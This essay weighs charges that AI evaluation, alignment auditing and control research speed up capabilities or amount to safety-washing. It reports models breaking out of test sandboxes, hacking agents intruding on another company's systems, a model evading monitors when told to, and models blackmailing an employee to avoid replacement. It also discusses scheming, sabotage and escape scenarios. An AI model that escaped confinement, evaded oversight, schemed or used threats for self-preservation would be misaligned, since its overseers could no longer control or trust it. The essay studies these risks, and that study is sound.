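# Do AI evaluation, auditing and control work reduce risk, speed up capabilities or serve as safety-washing?

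## What evaluation, auditing and control work is, and the two charges against it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also pay people to find out how dangerous those models are. These teams, and outside groups that work with them, test models for abilities that could do serious harm, look for signs that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and build safeguards in case it does. Some critics make the capabilities charge, that this work helps developers build more capable models and so makes the danger arrive sooner. Others make the charge of safety-washing, that it earns developers a reputation for safety while hardly restraining them. Defenders answer that without tests nobody would have evidence about the danger, that test results change what developers do, and that governments cannot regulate dangers unless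 someone can measure them.

### Capability evaluations, alignment audits and control

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations discussed here mostly test abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A high score is not enough to establish how dangerous a model is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much closer the model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm. It describes an experiment in which people without expertise tried to write a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who had a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those who had only the internet. But a trial that tested laboratory work instead of writing, with 153 participants and models from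 mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

When evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, they want to know the most it can do, so they give it tools, extra training and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation.

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits its developer did not intend. Whether a model is misaligned is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, while a model that breaks rules out of eagerness to help is misaligned even if it is too weak to do much damage. In its automated assessments, Anthropic looks for behaviour such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. It also runs more targeted tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*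 (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models into a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These figures describe what a model tends to do when a forbidden way out is available. An audit combines many such tests with other evidence, such as transcripts of the model's work inside the company.

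Control consists of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it, so people who work on control do not need to know whether the model's goals are good. For example, a monitor can halt an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) when the agent starts copying files it has no permission to touch, whether it is hostile or confused. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field's methods, treats control as something to test separately. Evaluators check whether the safeguards still hold when a model actively works against them.

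Developers' own staff do much of this work, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026. Third-party evaluators do some of the rest. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete alone, and Apollo Research, founded in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive or scheme. Governments have their own institutes, the most prominent being the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute, METR and a group named Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, which outsiders can do only if the developer gives them early access.

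### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows where in a model's development a test result can make a difference. OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy on which test results call for which precautions, is called the Preparedness Framework and dates from December 2023. It contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must take stronger precautions. The upper threshold for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

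In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was not among them, but OpenAI halted some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Early in August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Nobody outside the company was yet using the model as a product. Test results can therefore affect internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, well before any decision about public release.

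OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known security flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that those flaws might have been in its training data, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on this set, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. Experts then gave it a hardened browser, and it built an attack that took over the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

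Under the framework, this meant that OpenAI could release Astra only if it showed that its safeguards were strong enough. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitors that can stop an agent in the middle of a task. It also checked the model's alignment with tests modelled on the July incident, which placed very hard hacking tasks next to security infrastructure that a model might attack instead of doing the work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the infrastructure in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and released Astra, but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Ordinary access also began in stages, first for a limited set of organisations and some days later for paying ChatGPT customers, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6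 Astra debuts* (2026).

The last document on this path is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

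A worse result could thus have changed Astra's training, its use by staff, the precautions around it or the terms of its release, and outsiders could dispute what the card reported. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose what would count as crossing them and made the decision. According to OpenAI (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results when the company released its o3 model in April 2025.

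Comparing a model with a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic distinguishes a model that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) from one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, but acknowledges some uncertainty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that such assessments remain "a function of vibes". He wrote that Anthropic gathers a mass of data, sees the numbers rise a little and then decides whether the rise is enough. He added that most of these decisions were good.

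### Capabilities research, by intent and by effect

People on both sides of the dispute use the phrase "capabilities research", but not always with the same meaning. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), an audio edition of Scott Alexander's blog, described it as "the work of researching bigger and better AI" and complained that the AI world hardly separates it from safety work, as if Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. This seems to define the term by intent, so that capabilities researchers are those who are trying to make AI better. The term can also be defined by effect, to cover any work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose.

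The two definitions can easily classify the same work differently. Suppose a safety team writes very hard hacking tasks to learn when models become dangerous. This is safety research by intent, but if developers then use those tasks as a training target, it becomes capabilities research by effect. This is plausible, since Grey and Segerie point out that benchmarks steer AI development as well as measuring it. Conversely, a training method that its inventors hope will beat every rival, but that doesn't work, is capabilities research by intent only.

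Some cases are hard to classify even under the definition by effect. OpenAI trained Astra to stay within the limits its users set. An agent that stays within those limits is safer, but customers can also let it do longer and more valuable jobs unsupervised. Whether it is now "able to do more" depends on whether we count only what the model could do or also what people will let it do.

Whether the work reduces risk depends on its effects, since good intentions do not make a powerful model less dangerous. The charge that it speeds up capabilities also needs to be defined by effect, because few evaluators set out to build stronger models, and a critic who had to prove that intent would have almost no case.

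### The word "safety-washing"

The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' term for companies misleadingly presenting themselves or their products as better for the environment than they are. Writers usually credit "greenwashing" to Jay Westerveld, who had in mind hotel bathroom notices that ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, which also saves the hotel money on laundry.

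Scholl (2022) proposed applying the idea of greenwashing to AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post of 1 July on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. He wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned that his source was hostile to the company. He expected more people to misrepresent their projects as helpful to AI alignment as the field drew more money and attention. His example was a new firm that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

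Scholl also guessed in his post that the towel notices do slightly more good than harm. He objects to the misleading picture they give, but on his account the activity behind it may still be worth something. A company's safety work can likewise be useful even if the company profits from it and exaggerates its benefits.

Scholl was probably not the first to use the word. A reader who had worked in AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing it often then; Scholl replied that he had searched before writing and found little. In January 2023 a similar post, drafted before its author noticed Scholl's, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It extended the term to companies that mislead people about how much they prioritise safety, for example by showing off a safety team to the press while giving it little power. One reader objected to the parallel with greenwashing, arguing that anyone can check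 a company's carbon emissions but researchers do not agree on what makes AI safe, so the accusation could be used to attack people who favour a different approach. The objection has force, because a critic who calls a test safety-washing needs some account of what a useful test would have been.

The meaning has since shifted. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) titled their statistical study of safety benchmarks *Safetywashing*, and Grey and Segerie define safetywashing as misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *Heiliger Dankgesang*, used "safety washed" for a different complaint, that early Claude models refused harmless requests.

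### Why the charges are separate

Grey and Segerie's definition combines the two charges, since it describes work that makes models more capable and is falsely labelled as safety. It is better to separate them. The capabilities charge is that the work makes AI more capable, or makes it so sooner. The safety-washing charge is that the work does little or nothing to make AI safer, whatever its promoters claim.

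If a demanding test of hacking ability leads a developer to hold back a dangerous model, and a rival later trains on the published tasks, the test has worked as claimed but has also advanced capabilities. A company that runs an easy test, ignores the result and advertises the score is safety-washing, but this doesn't make its models stronger. Both charges would apply to Scholl's interface company if his reading of its plans was right. When engineers use a private test to find a fault, and fix it before release without otherwise improving the model, neither charge is strong.

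Evidence against one charge can support the other. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Mythos for vetted customers and Fable for everybody. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to offer the model to all users. If those safeguards work, the charge of safety-washing fails, but a critic may say that they have opened a larger market for a very capable model and so helped to pay for its successor. If they do not work and Anthropic relies on them anyway, both charges hold.

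Neither charge requires bad faith. A reader of Scholl's post commented that he had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and had come to think he had chosen something that looked like a contribution to safety without a convincing account of how it would become one. In the same discussion, Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the benchmark study, recommended that researchers who claim to reduce catastrophic risk complete a questionnaire in their papers, with evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. Another reader predicted that this would become a box-ticking exercise, because almost any AI paper has some remote connection with preventing catastrophe. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that even a weak written argument gives critics something specific to attack.

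## The view that safety work helps developers build more capable models

Critics who argue that safety work advances capabilities have at least three mechanisms in mind. Safety work may teach developers how to improve their models (the knowledge channel). It may make an otherwise untrusted model fit for paid work (the usefulness channel). Or it may persuade developers that they can safely build more capable models (the confidence channel). Each mechanism depends on different premises, so a rebuttal of one often doesn't address the others.

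### Knowledge, usefulness and confidence

A test shows engineers where a model fails, and a tool for inspecting a model's inner workings may show them why. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that such tools can help companies turn models into products. He adds that researchers who hear from safety colleagues about a dangerous ability may feel inspired to build it. Knowledge from safety work speeds up capabilities only if it is new to the people who build models, reaches them, and helps them improve the model in general. A finding can easily fail the last condition. For example, learning that a model can help someone recover a virus does not teach an engineer how to make the model better at anything.

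On this view, safety work can speed up capabilities by making AI products useful enough to sell. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that nobody can make money from a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, so fixing this fault also creates a market for the robot. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of chatbots. In the mid-2010s Paul Christiano began to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers more like those they prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public. ChatGPT's success then helped to start a heavily funded race to build systems far more capable than people.

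RLHF is probably the critics' best historical case, but it supports only part of their claim. It changes how a model behaves in every conversation, whereas an audit or a capability evaluation changes nothing until somebody acts on the result. It is also unclear how much later a polite chatbot would have arrived without Christiano, since any company that wanted to sell one had reason to look for a similar method. Control is closer to RLHF than testing is. Redwood Research, the non-profit that proposed control as a research programme, aims for safety first and usefulness second, according to *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. In general, making models more useful through safety work leads to more capable models only if distrust, rather than lack of skill, keeps a model out of some kinds of work, safety researchers remove that distrust sooner than product engineers would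 have, and the resulting money or labour goes into stronger models.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) is the clearest statement of the confidence channel. Dai divides safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and those they cannot, though he admits that the division is a matter of degree. He argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well deploy it with problems they don't see. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait while leaving the hidden problems unsolved. Dai concludes that such work has low or even negative value for preventing human extinction, because it hastens the arrival of powerful AI much as capabilities research does.

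Dai's argument works only if leaders actually hold back. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra fits this premise, since the company's framework allowed a release only once it had shown that its safeguards were strong enough. But a critic who thinks developers will release anything profitable, whatever their safety staff report, cannot use the argument, because on that view developers had no restraint for safety work to remove.

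### Why arriving sooner might be worse

All three channels also depend on a premise about timing. If safety work makes AI less dangerous but also brings it forward by some months, critics must explain why the earlier arrival matters more. Nielsen's answer is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at almost everything, could find what he calls a recipe for ruin in years instead of centuries. Such a recipe is a technology cheap and simple enough for a small group to make and destructive enough to kill most of humanity. Candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed copies of natural ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. Nobody knows whether any such recipe would work. A superintelligence would be just as dangerous in this respect if it obeyed its owners perfectly.

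Nielsen argues that people are protected against this danger by better government, control of dangerous materials and other defences spread through society, which take time to build. Companies pay for alignment research (work on giving AI the goals its developers intend) because customers want well-behaved products, but hardly anyone has a similar commercial reason to pay for these other defences. Nielsen also doubts that a model will stay well behaved once other people have it. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic viruses.

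Some readers accused Nielsen of wanting rogue AI. He replied with an analogy to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help, but training only the arms would eventually make the swimmer worse. He argues that alignment is likewise one part of making AI safe, and that people who treat it as the whole may do harm. He proposes that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

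If, as Nielsen argues, the market supplies alignment research because it is profitable, companies would have funded much of it without the idealists, and the idealists have sped up capabilities less than he fears. He could reply that they were unusually good at this research, which is plausible in Christiano's case but hard to establish for the field as a whole.

### Wentworth's case against control research

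John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) criticizes control research specifically. He says this research deals only with scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers and works against them, and only in the first systems able to transform research, which he expects to have roughly human ability. He thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

Wentworth's simplified model has two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so supporters of control hope that early systems will do the research, with safeguards to stop them from causing a disaster while they do it. He thinks the most likely disaster starts when a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence and the AI produces "slop", his term for work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company cannot test the answer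 without building the superintelligence it is trying to align, and its alignment team has experience only with weaker systems. It believes the answer, goes ahead, and discovers the mistake too late or never. The AI does not scheme in this scenario, so safeguards against scheming would not prevent the disaster.

This can happen in many ways. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments for its favourite ideas. When the team asks the AI to attack its own proposal, the AI may give a defence that sounds convincing but has a fatal gap. Or somebody may examine the AI with good tools and conclude that it isn't scheming, but still not know whether its research is right. Wentworth notes that many researchers put the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for scheming but believes the other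 dangers are much larger.

The argument so far is that control is nearly irrelevant, which is a weaker claim than that it helps developers build more capable models. Confidence links the two claims. A company that has good safeguards and has satisfied itself that its AI is not plotting may trust the AI's research more than it should. Wentworth describes early AI making people think they can handle stronger AI as a central path to catastrophe.

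One reader asked whether developers would notice the slop if they gave the same AI problems with checkable answers. Wentworth expected the AI to do well on those problems. He thought it might make real discoveries in physics or biology and still produce slop about alignment, because when evaluators can't check an answer, training rewards whatever fits their prejudices. If he is right, the discoveries would increase the risk by giving the company a reason to trust the AI's alignment work when it shouldn't.

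Another reader complained that the list of failures was not really about control, because some of them, such as leaders who want the alignment team only for show, are failures of management that no technical research addresses, and the others would ruin any kind of safety research. Wentworth conceded that other fields share the problem to some extent, but he thought technical understanding does help managers. His example was electrical engineering, which people understand so well that ordinary companies and regulators can work with it.

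*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) accepts that slop may be the main danger and infers that, if so, capabilities research and alignment research have converging interests. An AI that produces less slop is a better researcher in every field, including the design of stronger AI. Wentworth's argument is therefore hard to use in support of the charge that safety work advances capabilities, because people who work on the problem he considers most important are more open to that charge than the control researchers he criticises.

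Another reader replied with invented numbers for the two-stage model. If early AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, survival rises to 0.95%. If a billion spent on alignment lowers the second risk to 98%, survival rises to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were well worth funding. On these figures, the alignment spending raises survival by eighteen times as much, which is close to Wentworth's point. The calculation also assumes that control has no effect on the second stage. If the confidence that control creates reduced the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1% to below 0.947%, the whole benefit of control would be gone.

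### Whether safety research would gain as much as capabilities research

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, one of the main proponents of control, replied under the post that it was a reasonable account of control's limits. He did not accept that control should therefore receive less than, say, 20% of the total effort on safety. Preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale seemed robustly good to him, and he thought sceptics bore some of the burden of proof. He added that control also includes getting useful research out of AIs that scheme against their developers, which his team had studied less.

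This addition raised the concern that the techniques would also be useful for capabilities research. A commenter asked why people would not use them to speed up research on superintelligence at least as much as research on alignment. Suppose that, at the present pace, superintelligence is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twenty. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in one year and the solution in two. Superintelligence still comes first, and everyone else has had one year to prepare instead of ten.

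Shlegeris answered that this was a general argument against any intervention that "increases the space of options that AI developers have", though he said it might still be correct. He thought it was a good bet to develop methods that let people get the same benefit from AI with less risk. The commenter replied that if scheming visibly prevented early AIs from doing useful research, a company that overcame the obstacle would have a stronger commercial reason to build smarter ones. The commenter agreed that the argument was general, and said it applied to most alignment plans that do not include a pause in development at some point. Shlegeris replied that control was not a complete plan and had not been presented as one.

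Nielsen would happily apply his objection to most alignment research, and its breadth does not refute it. Control's defenders need some reason to think that control helps safety research more than it helps capabilities research, and other participants in the discussion tried to supply one. One suggested that a scheming AI would by default hold back more on safety research than on capabilities research, so overcoming its reluctance would mostly recover safety research. Another was unsure, because a superintelligence might wipe out earlier AIs along with humanity, which would give those AIs a motive to sabotage capabilities research instead. But capabilities research usually has clearer measures of success, so an AI would find it harder to do this work badly without anyone noticing. A third reply was that the harm is limited, because forcing work out of schemers can speed up superintelligence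 only by as much as they would otherwise have slowed it down. These are sensible considerations, but they depend on the motives of systems that nobody has yet observed.

The commenter would have felt better about control if its advocates had clearly included a pause in their strategy. The advocates replied that they had never recommended control alone. Redwood Research has since moved closer to what the commenter wanted. In a November 2026 post on its blog, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield favoured restricting the computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities, perhaps by law. Such a limit would answer much of the objection about speed, but without one, control researchers still have to hope that safety gets its share of the benefit.

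Wentworth returned to the discussion eight months later. He thought that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed, which was over whether scheming by early AIs is unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, but that neither had argued it out. He did not seem to mind, and said that not every debate is worth having.

### Kulveit's dam

A reader of Wentworth's post raised a different concern, that by preventing minor disasters, control might also prevent the fear that would make people take the larger danger seriously. Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) develops this idea, though Kulveit warns that it is mostly a guess about how things will go. If alignment is going reasonably well, Kulveit writes, control has little effect. If alignment is failing, control mostly stops AIs that society would have stopped anyway, because it is very hard for a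 single agent to overpower the world's governments and other institutions. But society would have stopped them publicly and with some damage, which would have given people a warning shot, an incident that does limited harm and alerts them to a greater danger.

He expects an incident that safeguards stop inside a company to prompt much less action, because the company has every incentive to play it down and will probably announce in vague terms that its safety systems worked as designed. He argues that control therefore prevents the medium-sized accidents that might have led to serious action, but not the catastrophes that are too large for it to stop.

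Kulveit compares control to a dam that can hold back the floods that come every year, five years or ten years, but not the one that comes every fifty, when the dam may even burst. Because the river now seems safe, people build houses beside it, and the great flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam. In this comparison, people stop seeing floods and also move closer to the water. The first effect requires only an uninformed public, while the second requires developers to take larger risks because they feel protected, known as risk compensation.

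Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, thought the worry was real but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to gather evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. An AI trying to gain power, he argued, might run an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers, sabotage research, insert hidden flaws into future models, or manipulate the people around it. None of these would alarm the public, because outsiders would never see them, and if the company didn't catch them, nobody would. Only an escape might cause a greater reaction if it succeeded than if the company prevented it. Even then, the AI would have to be strong enough to escape and do obvious damage, but too weak to have any real chance of taking over. Greenblatt thought this combination unlikely, and expected that AIs would seldom kill people openly until they had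 a plausible chance of winning.

Kulveit was not persuaded, partly because he thinks it matters a great deal whether the "we" who catch a misbehaving AI are the public or a company's safety team. He argued that air travel became safer because fatal accidents forced governments to act, even where people in the industry already knew about the faults. He asked whether Greenblatt expected any AI company to shut down after catching its own model in sabotage. He also cited Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Its strange behaviour frightened some people outside the companies, and he guessed that proper control would have kept it from becoming public. Greenblatt didn't think Sydney had done much to motivate a response.

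This dispute stems from a disagreement about how the severity of accidents will be distributed. Kulveit expects accidents to range fairly smoothly from trivial to catastrophic, which would leave mid-sized ones for control to prevent. Greenblatt expects almost no mid-sized accidents, because a capable schemer would wait. Kulveit distrusts the method of listing failures and reasoning from the list, and thinks that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes when they try to hide. Greenblatt's reply seems stronger for patient schemers, and Kulveit's for AIs that misbehave clumsily or without a long-term plan.

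The incidents of mid-2026 suggest that the clumsy kind exists. After them, *The control paradox* (2026) expressed concern about the natural and seemingly logical reaction of adding more control and monitoring. However, according to Redwood Research, the break-in at Hugging Face led to an investigation and joint report by Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members, rather than a bland announcement. This is only weak evidence against Kulveit, because he was discussing incidents that safeguards stop, which a company can keep quiet more easily than an attack on someone else's systems.

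One commenter on Kulveit's post also objected on moral grounds, calling it "naïvely evil" to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit protested that he did not want anybody to create warning shots deliberately. The commenter replied that Kulveit still favoured not averting them. Returning to the dam analogy, the commenter said that there are already houses by the river, and that Kulveit would leave them to the flood because he expects other people to build there later. The commenter accepted that rescue can be wrong if it makes extinction more likely, but thought people should be very slow to plan around mistakes they expect others to make. Another objection was that the argument would justify too much. If damage from escaped AI is useful because it alarms people, then publishing the most capable models for anyone to download should be even more useful, and few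 people worried about extinction would welcome that.

### Ellen's case against safety research inside the companies

Ellen makes the broadest claim, arguing in February 2024 that a technical safety researcher who works at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm on average. Besides the knowledge and usefulness channels, he gives reasons about the companies themselves. Their other engineers, he writes, make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world faster than safety researchers can find ways to contain them. Competition also changes the companies' priorities. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research with commercial uses, OpenAI went into partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. An employee who joined to work on safety may be told to do something else, and must then obey or leave. Long hours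 among well-paid colleagues, he adds, are also bad for one's judgement. Finally, a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic people for capabilities research, so safety staff may contribute to stronger models without working on them.

His evidence for the point about orders is thin. He mentions a rumour, which he says he could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini for release. A later version of the broad claim, in Joe Rogero's *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), relies on how companies divide their resources. Rogero argues that an aligned superintelligence needs massively more resources than one that merely functions, and that the leading companies devote most of theirs to the latter. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit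 that has long warned about superintelligence.

Ellen also wanted the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at these companies. Benjamin, a member of its staff, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed, and that working at such a company, even outside the safety teams, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety takes it, and the company carries on as before. The commenter added that an organisation's beliefs tend to converge over time, so a company in which some people keep saying that AI could kill everyone is likely to become more careful than one in which nobody says it. The commenter therefore thought that even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking.

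This reply is more convincing for one vacancy than for a whole community. Ellen had already objected that treating the matter as an individual decision is limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations publicly advised against these jobs, he argued, many people would see that they might have to restrict the companies' work. He would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join the companies than the talented idealists whom 80,000 Hours was encouraging to apply. Some of his reasons against taking these jobs depend on being an employee. They apply weakly, if at all, to METR's staff, who do not take orders from OpenAI's managers or mix with its engineers every day. The knowledge, usefulness and confidence channels still apply to METR's staff.

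### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can already check several of the premises, including whether a safety tool improves a model's general ability, whether developers train on tasks that were written as warnings, and whether customers give an AI agent more work once it has better safeguards. Company records could show whether an unsolved safety problem delayed a release and whether a new safeguard ended the delay, but outsiders seldom see them. If Kulveit is right, governments and the public react less to an incident that a company stopped than to a similar one that did damage outside the company, and anyone can check this. In each case, it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise, because a developer may well have found the same improvement, or made the same decision, a few months later without help from safety researchers.

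Other premises are empirical too, but concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Nobody can yet observe whether a company will accept a false solution to the alignment of superintelligence, or which kind of research a capable schemer would choose to sabotage. *When is AI safety research harmful* lists several more unknowns on which the answer depends, including how difficult AI safety is, how much risk the people who deploy AI are willing to take, and how harmful it is to speed up capabilities. For now, people can do little better than argue about these questions from weaker models and other technologies.

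The objection to letting harm happen is a moral one. Someone could accept all of Kulveit's predictions, including that a frightening accident would save lives in the end, and still think it wrong not to prevent it.

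## The view that evaluations are safety-washing

Evaluations could do harm even without making AI models more capable, if they make developers look supervised when nobody has the power to stop them. Gabriel Alfour made the fullest recent case for this view in a 2026 LessWrong essay. He thinks evaluation work should receive no further money or attention, and that it may be right to end it altogether. He mainly criticizes METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which he thinks mostly help AI companies with public relations.

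Alfour has a stake in the dispute. He advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and recommends it to readers who now fund or work on evaluations. He also helped to found ControlAI, according to its profile *Gabriel Alfour*, and co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up.

### Tests without a law behind them

Alfour begins with Apollo's explanation of how its evaluations are supposed to reduce risk. Apollo's first two assumptions are that regulations require independent audits and that they require action when an evaluation finds something worrying. Alfour says that no such regulations exist, so a company that receives a worrying result is free to carry on. As far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. OpenAI's limits on Astra don't contradict him, since OpenAI imposed them under its own framework. He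 concludes that evaluations are of little use until the law forbids dangerous models, and that evaluators should be working to pass that law.

Two readers replied that relevant laws do exist. One listed the EU's AI Act and laws in New York, California, Texas and South Korea, and the other said the EU's code of practice requires external evaluations. Alfour's flat denial is therefore too strong, though such laws may not require a company to act on a bad result.

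A better reply is that the law is indeed too weak, but that this is a reason to develop evaluations now. Legislators can pass a rule more easily if somebody already knows how to enforce it. If competent evaluators exist, a law only has to make companies work with them. Otherwise, legislators must create a broad authority and trust it to invent the methods later, which takes more political will and may produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. Alfour himself quotes Apollo's hope that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour will persuade people to propose regulation, so Apollo seems to expect evaluations to help bring about the law that they need.

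Some tests are meant to influence policymakers. In Anthropic's blackmail exercise, models in a fictional company threatened to reveal an employee's secret to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Alfour says that ControlAI now tends to cite this exercise, along with a report on models that resist being shut down, instead of the evaluators' findings. He does not reject all testing, but he thinks technical measurements do little to persuade politicians when presented without any mention of extinction.

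His other complaint, that evaluations draw effort away from passing laws, depends on what the evaluators would otherwise do. In a separate discussion of developers' safety frameworks, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to a plan based on evaluations, in which companies would promise to slow down if their models passed certain thresholds. Habryka thinks the plan has failed and that the effort should have gone into telling policymakers directly about the danger.

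METR's head, Beth Barnes, replied that METR had not taken much of the field's talent. She said that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant then named fourteen people at METR, including Barnes, who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on something related. Barnes answered that many of them had never held a full-time technical safety job, but acknowledged that she had overstated her case. She added that Anthropic had hired far more experienced safety researchers than METR had. The exchange does not show that METR's staff would otherwise have become campaigners, since many are technical researchers whose most likely alternative may well have been other technical research.

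It is unclear how much they would have achieved if they had campaigned. One participant in Habryka's discussion said he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI down immediately, and more for rules based on evaluations. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most politicians have never heard of extinction risks from AI, and that think tanks worry about respectability when they should be informing people. His evidence includes ControlAI's briefings of more than 150 British representatives and two debates in the House of Lords. A critic in the comments on *The Spectre* was not convinced that this approach was working, and did not consider a statement signed by 35 members of parliament good evidence.

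The voluntary document that American AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is a weak example of what Alfour fears, which is that evaluations will displace regulation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and that the government signalled it would not regulate for now. But President Trump had shown little interest in regulating AI anyway, so there was probably no law for the evaluations to displace.

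### Who has to prove what

Alfour also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Leading AI researchers warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to make powerful systems safe. Alfour thinks this disagreement is reason enough to stop, and that a company that wants to continue should have to prove beyond a shadow of doubt that its work will not kill everyone. He argues that evaluators instead assume companies may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. He adds that evaluators cannot certify safety even if they want to, and quotes the UK institute's statement that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

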